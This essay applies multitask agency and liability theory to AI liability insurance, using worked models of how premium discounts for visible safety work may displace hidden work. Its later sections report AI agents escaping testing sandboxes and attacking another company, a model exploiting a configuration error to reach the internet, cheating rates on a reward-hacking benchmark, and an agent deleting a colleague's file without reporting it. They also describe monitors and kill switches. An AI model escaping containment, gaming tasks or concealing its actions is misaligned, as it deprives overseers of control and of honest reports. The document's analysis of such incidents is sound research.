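A reward for visible work can reduce hidden work only if the agent would do some hidden work without a reward. If the teacher had never led discussions without extra pay, a bonus for drill could not reduce them, and the school could set the bonus as if drill were her only task. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore assume that people enjoy working up to some limit and need incentives only to go beyond it. Economists who modelled a single task could ignore this unrewarded effort because it did not affect the best contract.

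A company can have reasons to do hidden safety work even if its insurer does not reward it. The most direct is that the company must pay its retained loss, the part of any damages that its insurance does not cover. Customers may also pay more for a dependable model, and staff may care about safety or enjoy the research. The same mathematics can include these benefits by subtracting them from the company's cost of effort, as Holmstrom and Milgrom do with the personal benefits an employee gets from private activities.

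Rewards for visible work can reduce hidden work even when staff are motivated. *Job Design, Learning & Intrinsic Motivation* (2021) models employees who value what they learn at work. In the model, incentive pay shifts their effort from learning to output without destroying that motivation. The result is theoretical, not experimental, but it suggests that a laboratory's curious researchers could still shift their effort towards whatever its insurer rewards.

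Some developers do research that no insurer asks for. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched "moonshot" safety research projects planned under its own Frontier Safety Roadmap.

Public commitments encourage hidden work less reliably. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such commitments in 2023, discusses them in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about Anthropic's written safety framework. He hoped they would act as "forcing functions", making companies work hard on safeguards because falling short would be embarrassing. But embarrassment depends on outsiders noticing a failure, so it mainly encourages visible work. It could even add to the incentive a premium discount gives companies to favor that work.

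Competition makes delaying a release the kind of hidden work a company is least likely to do without a reward. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic justified its February 2026 revision of the framework mainly by arguing that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add safeguards and its rivals did not. The assumption that developers do hidden work without a reward is therefore more plausible for safety research, which may also improve the product, than for delay. If a developer would never have delayed a release anyway, a discount for certificates cannot be the reason it doesn't.

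### Precise measures of the wrong thing

In the teacher's case, test scores were an incomplete measure of something the school wanted. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that when an agent's pay depends on something other than the principal's actual goal, the contract generally fails to produce the best effort, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. Making the measure more precise does not solve this, because the agent is still paid for something other than the goal.

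Holmström's lecture gives a simple example in which real work and manipulation raise the measure equally, but the principal values only the real work. Suppose the two cost the agent the same, and doing one does not change the cost of the other. If the principal pays the full value of real work for each unit of measured performance, the agent does as much manipulation as real work, and the total cost of the effort equals the value of the real work, leaving no gain. The best payment is half that rate, and it produces half the gain that would be possible with a measure of real work alone. Holmström compares the manipulation to events at the bank Wells Fargo, where some branch managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but they cost it $185 million in penalties and damaged its reputation.

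AI developers can face similar incentives even without insurance. Under Anthropic's earlier framework, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI reports that Anthropic said it revised the framework partly because this rule discouraged such declarations. The distortion can occur again when the developer trains its model. A developer that earns a discount for a test score may train its model to earn that score too. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the theories of Baker and of Holmstrom and Milgrom to AI systems, treating the designer as the principal and the system as the agent.

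Feltham and Xie's 1994 model makes it possible to calculate how much a poorly aligned measure costs. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, restates it and separates the loss from poor alignment from the loss due to noise. One list of numbers, *d*, gives the value of each task to the principal, and another, *y*, gives the effect of each task on the measure. Treated as arrows, the two lists have an angle *β* between them. If the tasks are independent and equally costly, the share of the possible gain that the best contract achieves is

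*cos²β × 1 / (1 + rσ²/(y·y))*

where *r* is again the agent's dislike of risk, *σ²* is the variance of the noise, and *y·y* is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *y*. With no noise, the second factor is 1 and only the angle matters.

When tasks are independent, a poorly aligned measure does not reduce hidden work. The loss comes from effort that the reward either fails to encourage or wastes. The measure does less damage when the tasks are complements, meaning that each makes the other easier. Budde gives an example in which the principal values only one of two tasks but the measure counts both equally. Without noise, the best contract achieves half of the possible gain if the tasks are independent and three quarters if they are complements. Keeping test records might resemble the unvalued task, since the records prevent no accidents themselves but make real testing easier.

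The same formula lets us compare two kinds of insurance check, one confirming that a safeguard exists and the other measuring how well the system resists attack. Suppose a unit of visible work prevents $3 of harm and a unit of hidden work prevents $4. Rewarding an error-free checklist that registers only the visible work would achieve 36 percent of the possible gain. Rewarding an attack test that responds equally to both would achieve 98 percent without noise, and 49 percent if noise halved the test's value. On these invented figures, the insurer would do better to reward the noisy test than the error-free checklist.

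## What happens when the reward is a discount on liability insurance?

A premium discount differs from a teacher's bonus because it comes with insurance. The insurance weakens the developer's reason to do hidden work, and the discount then draws effort towards visible work. The simple model below separates the two effects. It applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to an insurance policy, but it is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

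### A model with two kinds of safety work

A developer does *a* units of visible work and *b* units of hidden work, where neither can be negative. Each unit of visible work cuts the expected loss by *A* and each unit of hidden work cuts it by *B*, for a total reduction of *Aa + Bb*. The work costs *a²/2 + b²/2 + gab*. The squared terms make each additional unit cost more than the last. The value of *g* lies between −1 and 1, and the two kinds of work are substitutes if it is positive and complements if it is negative.

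The insurer pays a share *c* of any loss and takes *d* off the premium for each unit of visible work. The developer therefore saves only a share 1 − *c* of the loss its work prevents, plus the discount for visible work. A unit of visible work is worth *m₁ = (1 − c)A + d* to the developer, and a unit of hidden work is worth *m₂ = (1 − c)B*.

The developer adds each kind of work until the next unit costs as much as it is worth. The next unit of visible work costs *a + gb*, and the next unit of hidden work costs *b + ga*, so

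*a + gb = m₁* and *b + ga = m₂*.

Solving the two equations gives

*a = (m₁ − gm₂) / (1 − g²)* and *b = (m₂ − gm₁) / (1 − g²)*.

The discount raises *m₁*, which lowers hidden work in the formula whenever *g* is positive. For each unit of visible work that the discount adds, the developer does *g* fewer units of hidden work.

Suppose *A* is 4, *B* is 6, *g* is 0.5, and the insurer pays half of any loss. The first row of the table shows what the same developer would do without insurance.

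| Policy | Visible work | Hidden work | Loss prevented | Loss prevented minus cost of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1.33 | 5.33 | 37.33 | 18.67 |
| Half cover, no discount | 0.67 | 2.67 | 18.67 | 14.00 |
| Half cover, discount of 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 19.33 | 14.17 |
| Half cover, discount of 2 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 21.33 | 12.67 |

Insurance cover alone halves both visible and hidden safety work, reducing hidden work by 2.67 units. Adding a discount of 2 reduces hidden work by another 1.33 units, while adding a discount of 0.5 instead reduces it by another 0.33. In this example, moral hazard reduces hidden work more than effort substitution does, even at the larger discount. The table leaves out the benefit of sharing risk, which is the reason to buy insurance, so the first row does not show that developers should go without it.

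Trout cites Cohen and Dehejia (2004), who found strong evidence that drivers took less care as car insurance spread. This supports the cover effect, but it doesn't show how discounts affect care.

The last row shows that a discount can reduce expected claims and still waste money. Suppose the expected loss would be 100 if the developer did no safety work, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. Raising the discount from zero to 2 cuts the insurer's expected claims from 40.67 to 39.33. The developer's premium, after the discount, and its retained loss each fall by 1.33, but its spending on safety rises by 4, so it ends up 1.33 worse off. It does the extra work because, once the insurer has set its prices, each unit of visible work earns the discount.

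### When a discount raises the risk

In the example, the discount of 2 wastes money but still reduces the risk. Each extra unit of visible work prevents 4 of loss but displaces half a unit of hidden work, which would have prevented 3, so expected loss falls by *A − gB*, or 1. As long as the developer does some of both kinds of work, a discount raises the risk only if *gB* is greater than *A*.

If visible work is half as effective, so that *A* is 2, the discount increases losses from accidents instead of reducing them. Without a discount, the developer does no visible work and 3 units of hidden work, which prevent 18 of loss. A discount of 1 leads it to do 0.67 units of visible work but cut its hidden work to 2.67 units, which together prevent 17.33 of loss.

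If the two kinds of work help each other, the discount increases hidden work as well as visible work. With *A* back at 4 and *g* at −0.5, a discount of 2 raises visible work from 4.67 to 7.33 and hidden work from 5.33 to 6.67. A developer whose interpretability researchers use the auditor's test results might be in this position.

A large enough discount can also lead the developer to stop doing hidden work entirely. In the original example this happens at a discount of 4, when the developer does 6 units of visible work. Beyond that point a bigger discount reduces risk again, because there is no hidden work left to displace, but the extra visible work costs more than the harm it prevents.

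### The best discount

The discount in the last row of the table, 2 per unit of visible work, leaves everyone together worse off than no discount would. An insurer might still offer it if it pays half of all losses and knows that a unit of visible work prevents 4 of loss, because each unit then saves it 2 in claims. This discount, *cA*, would be right if visible work were the only kind.

The mistake is to hold hidden work fixed. A developer choosing between the two kinds of work already takes account of its own share of any change in losses. It ignores only the insurer's share. To make it take account of the whole effect, the discount should equal the insurer's share of the net change in loss:

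*best d = c(A − gB)*

In the example this is ½ × (4 − 3), or 0.5, a quarter of the discount the insurer would offer if it ignored hidden work. If *A* were 2, the formula would give a negative discount, so the insurer should offer nothing. If the two kinds of work were complements, with *g* at −0.5, the insurer should offer 3.5, more than visible work saves it directly.

The best discount returns visible work to its uninsured level, which is 1.33 here. This holds for any values in the model, provided the developer does both kinds of work. Hidden work stays *cB* (3 units here) below its uninsured level, and no discount for visible work can close that gap when the two kinds compete.

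The formula fails when cover is very generous. With these numbers, if the insurer pays more than about 77 percent of losses, the developer has so little reason to do hidden work that protecting what remains of it is no longer worthwhile. The insurer should then offer the full *cA* and accept that hidden work will stop. A small discount therefore makes sense only if the developer still bears a substantial share of its losses.

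Arnott and Stiglitz (1983) found a result of the same form in *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*. When insured people take too little care, a government should subsidise a good that prevents accidents unless the good is "very effort-retarding", in which case the government should tax it. For example, it should subsidise fire extinguishers if people who own one do not become much more careless. It might not subsidise a safer car if the driver becomes so complacent that accidents increase. In Arnott and Stiglitz's model the equipment makes care less useful, whereas in the model above visible work makes hidden work harder, but in both cases whoever sets the reward should first subtract the lost effort.

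Arnott and Stiglitz relied on government because they assumed that insurers could not see how much safety equipment each customer bought. They note that if insurers could see this and sell insurance and equipment as a package, they could achieve the same result without government. An AI insurer can see the certificate, so it is in roughly that position. Competition should also push it towards the best discount. With an expected loss of 100 before any safety work, the developer's total cost is 87.33 at a discount of 2 and 85.83 at a discount of 0.5. A rival that worked out the best discount could offer the cheaper policy and still cover its claims.

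### Can an insurer find the best discount?

An insurer could find the best discount without observing hidden work by offering different discounts to similar developers at random and comparing their claims. In the example, raising the discount from zero to 0.5 adds 0.67 units of visible work and cuts expected claims by 0.33. Claims fall by half a unit for each added unit of visible work, and that ratio is the best discount. The fall in claims already reflects any hidden work the developers gave up. Comparing certified developers with uncertified ones would not work, because developers that seek certificates may differ in how much research they do.

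The experiment needs a lot of policies. Suppose 10 percent of policyholders make a claim each year and the larger discount would reduce that to 9 percent. An insurer would need about 13,500 policies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. If only 1 percent made a claim, and the discount again cut claims by a tenth, it would need nearly 150,000 in each group. Insurers might one day have that many agent vendors as customers, but there are only a few frontier developers.

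An insurer cannot learn from claims about disasters that have never produced one, however many policies it sells. If it learned only from everyday claims, it could draw more effort away from the safety work it cannot check. The table splits the example's losses between everyday failures, which visible work mostly prevents, and catastrophes, which hidden work mostly prevents.

| | Everyday losses | Catastrophes | Both |
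|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented by a unit of visible work | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Prevented by a unit of hidden work | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total prevented with no discount | 5.00 | 13.67 | 18.67 |
| Total prevented with a discount of 1.5 | 11.00 | 9.67 | 20.67 |

An insurer studying everyday claims would find that each extra unit of visible work saves it 1.5, and would set the discount at 1.5 per unit, three times the best level. It would see everyday losses fall steeply in its claims record, while protection against catastrophes shrank by almost a third. After the cost of the extra work, the developer and insurer together would be 0.5 worse off than with no discount, and they might not find out for decades.

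Better measurement would solve part of the problem. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) links the losses an insurer has to price to the observable behaviour of AI agents, the setting they work in and the customers they could harm. Such a link would help an insurer estimate *A*, but the best discount also depends on *B* and *g*, which concern the work the insurer cannot see and how far that work competes with the work the insurer can see.

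An earlier model of AI insurance includes neither quantity and gives the developer only one kind of effort. In *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, Ge and Zhu (2023) consider a company whose software diagnoses Covid-19 and whose effort consists of collecting training data. More data makes the software more accurate. The insurer can see the company's losses but not its effort. It offers a premium and a coverage share, and the company decides how much data to collect.

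Ge and Zhu estimate that a healthy patient whom the software diagnoses as infected loses $216 in productivity during five days at home, while an infected patient whom it diagnoses as healthy causes about $4,700 in losses, mostly by infecting others. Suppose the software diagnoses 100 patients, the insurer pays half the losses, and more data would cut both error rates by two percentage points. In the model, society would gain $9,800 from the extra data but the company would gain only $4,900, so the company would collect the data only if doing so cost less than $4,900. This is ordinary moral hazard, and Ge and Zhu recommend the usual remedies, along with advice from the insurer on preventing losses.

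They also suggest that insurers demand proof of quality, such as inspection reports and at least 80 percent accuracy, and they conclude that insurance can then certify that a product is good. That conclusion is reasonable for a product whose accuracy anyone can test. But the company in their model has only one task, so a quality requirement can't draw effort away from another. We therefore can't use the model to judge whether the same requirement would lead a developer to neglect unmeasured work.

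### What the developer must pay for

The worked model assumes that the developer's liability equals the harm it causes. If liability were lower, even an uninsured developer would do too little hidden work. How accurate the assumption is depends first on the legal rule.

Unlike negligence, strict liability gives people a motive to take precautions that a court cannot observe, such as the driver's mirror checks. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) adds that a court may not know that a precaution exists, or may know too little about its costs and benefits to judge it. Under negligence, a construction firm might keep an old crane, knowing that an injured person would struggle to prove that the crane clearly needed replacing. Courts could face the same difficulties with interpretability research.

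In the worked model, the uninsured developer does 1.33 units of visible work and 5.33 of hidden work under strict liability. If a court instead applied a negligence rule with a clear standard of 1.33 units of visible work, the developer would meet the standard, owe nothing for accidents and have no financial reason to do any hidden work. Visible work would still be at the right level, but the loss prevented would fall from 37.33 to 5.33.

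Che (2016), in *Eliciting Multi-Dimensional Care through Liability and Regulation*, uses a richer model, in which the two sides can settle out of court, and finds that a shift to negligence may reduce care that nobody observes. Che also finds that uncertainty about the legal standard can be useful because it gives a relatively good incentive for unobserved care. If the developer in the example thought it had a 30 percent chance of losing in court even after meeting the visible standard, it would do 1.13 units of hidden work instead of none. Shavell makes the compatible point that there is too little incentive to take a precaution that courts might examine, and none to take one that they certainly will not examine.

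AI developers may be held to a legal standard based largely on visible safety measures. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts could treat voluntary frameworks, such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and a developer's own public safety commitments as evidence of reasonable practice. A developer could then have two reasons to concentrate on documented work: a lower premium and a better legal defence. Insurers would also have a reason to reward documents that help developers win lawsuits, since these would reduce claims whether or not they reduced harm. However, the paper also draws on a 1932 case about tugboats to argue that courts consider what is reasonable, not merely what is common. Following a framework would therefore not guarantee that a developer wins, so some of the uncertainty that Che finds useful would remain.

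Liability rules also affect how much of a dangerous activity people undertake. Shavell points out that a negligence rule gives a careful driver no reason to drive fewer miles, or a careful blasting company to blast less often, because neither pays for the accidents that happen despite their care. Strict liability gives both a reason to cut back. Delaying a model's release is a cutback of this kind. Under negligence, a developer that had met every standard of care would not reduce its liability by waiting another six months, but under strict liability it would avoid paying for harm the model might have caused in that time.

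American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Shavell wants them to drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, which he did not find in any other country he examined. An AI model that a large part of the population uses would probably count as common, although liability for defective products follows separate rules.

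Heavier liability does not always encourage hidden work. Samwer (2008), in *When Less Liability Leads to More Care*, applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to medical malpractice, treating liability as a negative reward. If courts punish lapses in one observable task more severely, a doctor may put more time into that task and less into care that is harder to observe, which can leave the patient worse off overall. In the worked model, a penalty for missing paperwork would have the same effect as a discount for having it. A penalty for the harm itself would strengthen the incentive to do both visible and hidden work.

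### When liability falls short of harm

Even under strict liability, a developer may lack the money to pay for all the harm it causes. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) notes that victims may also never sue, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to its source. If a firm with assets of 20 could cause harm of 100, and victims have an even chance of suing, the firm expects to pay only 10 when the harm occurs, so it takes as much care as if the harm were 10.

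Suppose the developer in the worked model pays for only half of the harm it causes, and the insurer again covers half of that payment. Before any discount, hidden work falls from 2.67 units to 1.33. The best discount for society rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because the developer now ignores more of the harm that its visible work prevents. But each extra unit of visible work saves the insurer only 0.25 in claims, so the insurer has no reason to offer a larger discount than that. Insurers would therefore reward visible work too little where it does more good than the hidden work it displaces.

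Shavell's remedy is to combine liability with regulation, since a regulator can require care from a firm that liability would not reach. But his model has only one kind of care, so requiring it cannot displace another kind. Several economists have since asked what happens when a regulator can see only part of a firm's care. Their results are relevant to insurance because an insurer that cannot observe all of a firm's safety work is likely to set its own standards and so become a kind of regulator, as Reinshagen (2010) notes in *Standards and Incentives in Safety Regulation*.

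A regulator can inspect a landfill's design but not the care its workers take with waste each day. *Risk-Sharing in the Design of Environmental Policy* (Segerson, 1986) shows that the owner should remain liable for some of the damage as long as this daily care affects the risk. A stricter design standard cannot make up for removing liability altogether. But if the owner dislikes risk, it should not bear the whole loss. Segerson used these results to criticise proposals to excuse companies from liability if they complied with environmental regulations. A law that excused AI developers from liability if they held an approved certificate would have the same flaw, since it would remove their financial reason to do safety work the certificate didn't cover.

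Bhole and Wagner (2008), in *The joint use of regulation and strict liability with multidimensional care*, find that combining regulation with strict liability can help even when firms have enough money to pay for all the harm they cause. In their model, a firm that causes harm may escape conviction. A court could correct for this by multiplying damages, such as by doubling them if firms escape half the time. They find that regulating visible care still improves the outcome, provided that society counts the firm's expected liability payments as a cost. As Reinshagen points out, though, the firm in their model chooses only between high and low visible care, and high care is always right. The model therefore cannot show whether a regulator might demand too much.

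Reinshagen's own model allows for that possibility. A government or large customer hires a firm to run a project that could fail disastrously. It can require some observable effort, such as compliance with technical standards, and pay a bonus if nothing goes wrong. The bonus is the firm's only reason to make unobservable effort, such as keeping staff alert. Requiring more observable effort does not make unobservable effort harder. Even so, the best contract for the customer requires too much observable effort and produces too little unobservable effort. The distortion grows as the firm's liability becomes more limited. This result also appears in a separate paper, *Standards and Incentives under Moral Hazard with Limited Liability*.

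To get the right amount of unobservable effort, the customer would have to offer the firm a bonus equal to the full value of success and recover the money by charging the firm if the project failed. A firm with limited liability cannot pay that charge, so the customer offers a smaller bonus and unobservable effort falls. The customer then requires extra observable effort to take back any profit the bonus would leave the firm. If it requires still more, it must raise the bonus to keep the firm willing to sign, and the larger bonus slightly increases unobservable effort.

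The figures below come from putting invented values into Reinshagen's equations. Success is worth 40 to the customer, and each kind of effort costs 50 times the square of the probability of success it adds. Effort is measured by the percentage points it adds to that probability.

| Most the firm can pay if the project fails | Observable effort | Unobservable effort |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 40 | 40 |
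| 8 | 42 | 30 |
| 0 | 48 | 20 |

Unobservable effort falls by half, which accounts for most of the damage, while observable effort rises by a fifth. Removing the excess standards would not restore the lost effort, because the standards did not displace it. The result applies less directly to an insurer, because an insurer competes for customers and doesn't receive the value of a successful project. It best fits a government or large customer that makes a developer insure itself and meet set standards, when the possible harm far exceeds the developer's assets.

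In another model, Reinshagen considers kinds of care that affect each other's usefulness rather than each other's cost. Suppose an AI company has an output filter that an inspector can check, and does research the inspector can't check that makes its model less likely to produce dangerous answers. Either can stop an accident if the other fails. A perfect filter can prevent only 10 percent of accidents if the research already prevents 90 percent, but it can prevent 80 percent if the research prevents only 20 percent, so the filter is more valuable when the research is weak. Reinshagen finds that when firms have very little incentive for unobservable care, a regulator should demand more observable care than would otherwise be ideal if one kind can substitute for the other, and less if each depends on the other.

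Che finds that regulating observed care may fail if observed and unobserved care are substitutes, but works if they are complements. The two papers' findings are compatible, because Che asks whether regulation is effective and Reinshagen asks how strict it should be. For an insurer, they mean that the same filter can be a substitute for research in two ways, with opposite implications for the discount. The insurer has a reason to offer a smaller discount for the filter if it competes with the research for the same engineers, and a reason to offer a larger one if it would catch problems that get through when the research is neglected.

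## Which AI safety work can an underwriter see, and how well does it track risk?

The worked model treats safety work as either visible or hidden, but most real safety work is partly both. An underwriter can count a developer's interpretability papers without knowing whether any of them made an AI model safer. She needs to know that the work happened, that the developer did it well and that it lowers losses before she can sensibly cut a premium for it.

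The table gives a rough judgement on each point for the main kinds of work at a frontier developer. Alignment research is work on making models do what their developers and users intend.

| Kind of work | Can an outsider see that it happened? | Can an outsider judge its quality? | Can anyone link it to lower losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluations | Yes | Partly, by rerunning them | Weakly, and mainly for everyday failures |
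| Certification | Yes | Yes, if the audit measures performance | Not until certified companies have a claims record |
| Safety framework | Yes | The text, but not always whether the company follows it | No |
| Red teaming | Yes, with access to the logs | Partly, because results depend on the attackers' skill | Perhaps, for attacks like the ones in the test |
| Security controls | Yes, with access | Yes, by attacking them | Plausibly, for break-ins and escapes |
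| Incident response | Yes, with access | Yes, by running drills | Plausibly, for harm that grows with time |
| Interpretability research | Yes, if the company publishes it | Specialists can | No |
| Alignment research | Yes, if the company publishes it | Specialists can, in part | Only through the behaviour of finished models |
| Delayed or cancelled release | Only if the company announces it | Rarely | No, because the harm never happens |

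No entry in the last column is a plain yes. Neither certificates nor research has a proven effect. An insurer that gives a discount for a certificate and nothing for research does so because it can write a certificate into a contract.

### Controls that an auditor can test

Security controls and incident response are the easiest kinds of work to check. In November 2026 OpenAI described its own in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its research models train without live internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, and teams of models test the isolated environments by trying to break out of them. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An auditor could check that figure by giving the order and timing the response, without knowing how the model works.

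The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. That is about fifty times as long. Some responses are faster, because the system pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet. For other misbehaviour, an underwriter who rewarded the 35 seconds would reward the part of the response that is easiest to time.

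Checking that a control exists is even less useful. An inspector who correctly recorded in June 2026 that OpenAI had isolated environments would have learned little about the risk. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes how OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from one such environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages. In September, another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

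Incident records look like a better guide because they cover things that went wrong. In November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, EconoTimes reports. But the number of incidents on record depends on how hard somebody looks. The British government's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its evaluations and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. NIST gives a similar warning about its own review of cheating by agents. A developer with poor monitoring would report fewer incidents than one with good monitoring, so an insurer that priced on the count would charge the poorly monitored developer less.

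Red teaming has a related weakness. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, counts 4,508 people in its public red teaming, of whom only 1,179 broke a model. A vendor that hired one of them at random would have about a three in four chance of getting someone who had broken nothing. That person's clean report might be honest, but an underwriter would need to know a good deal about the tester before giving it any weight.

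A certificate gathers checks like these into one document and can inherit their faults. It also goes out of date as agents improve. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it would double three times during a twelve-month policy, so a vendor that kept upgrading its model could be certified for one-hour tasks at the start and be selling eight-hour tasks by renewal. Quarterly retesting, as in AIUC-1, narrows this gap. It is still unknown whether certified vendors cause smaller losses.

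### Research that outsiders can count

Specialists can judge much of the research that an underwriter cannot, and some of them now work inside the laboratories. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees and rules on conflicts of interest. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic plans to have METR review Anthropic's incidents. An insurer could rely on these assessors' judgement, much as nuclear insurers relied on the industry's own inspectors.

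Even a favourable judgement from the assessors would not be enough for the insurer to set a price. Suppose researchers discover why a model sometimes reports a task as finished when it isn't. The finding lowers claims only if the developer acts on it, no cheaper fix would have worked as well, and customers would otherwise have relied on the false reports and sued. The assessors could vouch for the finding without knowing how often these conditions would hold.

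Insurers can price interpretability research more easily once a developer turns it into a control. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitoring includes classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. An auditor can run such a classifier on known cases of misbehaviour and count how many it catches. A discount based on the result would indirectly reward the research behind the tool, as in the refund vendor's case, but not research showing that a promising control method does not work, which might be worth more.

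OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally these would be safety cases, which argue that a system is safe enough and give evidence for each step. They would link research to risk more directly, because an underwriter could see which research findings the argument relies on and ask what would follow if one of them were wrong. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Until safety cases reach that standard, an insurer that rewarded them would partly be rewarding how well they were written.

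### A framework can stay in place while its content changes

Anthropic has had a written safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, continuously since September 2023. According to GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* contrasts the old binary trigger with the new version's more flexible set of responses. According to Firstpost, the company blamed competition from rivals and a lack of effective regulation.

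If an insurance application had asked whether the company had adopted a safety framework, the truthful answer would have been yes in both January and March.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) binds the company less than the previous version at the moment when binding would matter most. But it has chapters on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, and Anthropic says the revision adds measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. An underwriter who scored only what she could verify might well rate it above the old version. One would expect this pattern from a company rewarded for documents, but competition explains it well enough here, and there is no sign that insurers had anything to do with it.

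It is also unclear how much protection the old promise gave, since Anthropic wrote it and was free to rewrite it, as it later did. The company's actions may also differ from what its framework requires. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning in 2026, after it had dropped the commitment to pause. If that is correct, an underwriter who took the February revision to mean that Anthropic would never pause would have been wrong.

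The text also changes quickly. Anthropic's first four versions came out over 20 months, from September 2023 to May 2025. The next four came out in about three months, with version 3.3 taking effect on May 26, 2026, according to Anthropic's published version history. An independent rating of version 3.0 would have had to be checked against three later versions before the summer. Such a rating would also grade only what a company promises, so an insurer would still need evidence on whether the company keeps its promises.

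The existence of a safety framework is losing whatever value it had as a signal. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is organised around the Californian and European rules and draws on ISO 42001. Once the law requires every frontier developer to have a framework, an insurer can't use its existence to tell a careful developer from a careless one. The insurer has to read the framework and then find out what the developer does in practice.

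### Pauses that outsiders can see, and launches that they cannot

In 2026 OpenAI took an unusual number of safety measures that outsiders could see. In early August it slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier laboratory had made such a commitment for that reason before. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that later that month OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its testing environment. The September incident led to another pause in training and evaluation, from September 20 to October 1. On September 28 OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's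 *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

An insurer can sometimes verify a pause in training. With access to OpenAI's computing records, it could check that the training runs stopped on September 20 and restarted on October 1.

An underwriter could not work out how much harm the pause prevented. The harm prevented by delaying a release is the risk the withheld model would have posed during the delay, minus the risk from the older model that customers used in the meantime, plus any reduction in risk after launch from the extra weeks of work. Nobody can observe the risk from the withheld model, because the unfinished version never reached the public. Outsiders may not even know how long the delay was. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, Axios noted that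 the planned timing of its release was unclear. A company with no fixed launch date could announce a delay without giving anything up.

A pause is also ambiguous because it may show that a developer is careful, or that something went wrong which a more careful developer would have prevented. OpenAI stopped in September because a model had got through a gap in its defences. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. If Anthropic was right, it deserved the lower premium, and a discount for pausing would have gone to the wrong company. Otherwise, it should have stopped too. An underwriter could only tell which was true by judging the guardrails.

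Pauses are still somewhat useful as a signal, because a careless company can write a framework in a week but would be reluctant to idle its most valuable training runs. OpenAI says its pause puts it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That is OpenAI's own description, though, and a company that can't safely continue has less to lose by stopping.

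The hardest safety decision for an insurer to see is a company's choice to cancel a release without telling anyone. Trout suggests that insurers often find it harder to assess how carefully a firm acts than how much of a risky activity it undertakes. That is true of activity that takes place, such as the number of conversations an agent handles, but an insurer looking at a developer with three products cannot see a fourth that the developer decided not to build.

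### How well do test results track risk?

Tests of behaviour track the risk more closely than frameworks or pauses do, and Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, gives underwriters many of them. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating, and the scores vary widely. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using, without reporting it.

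| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

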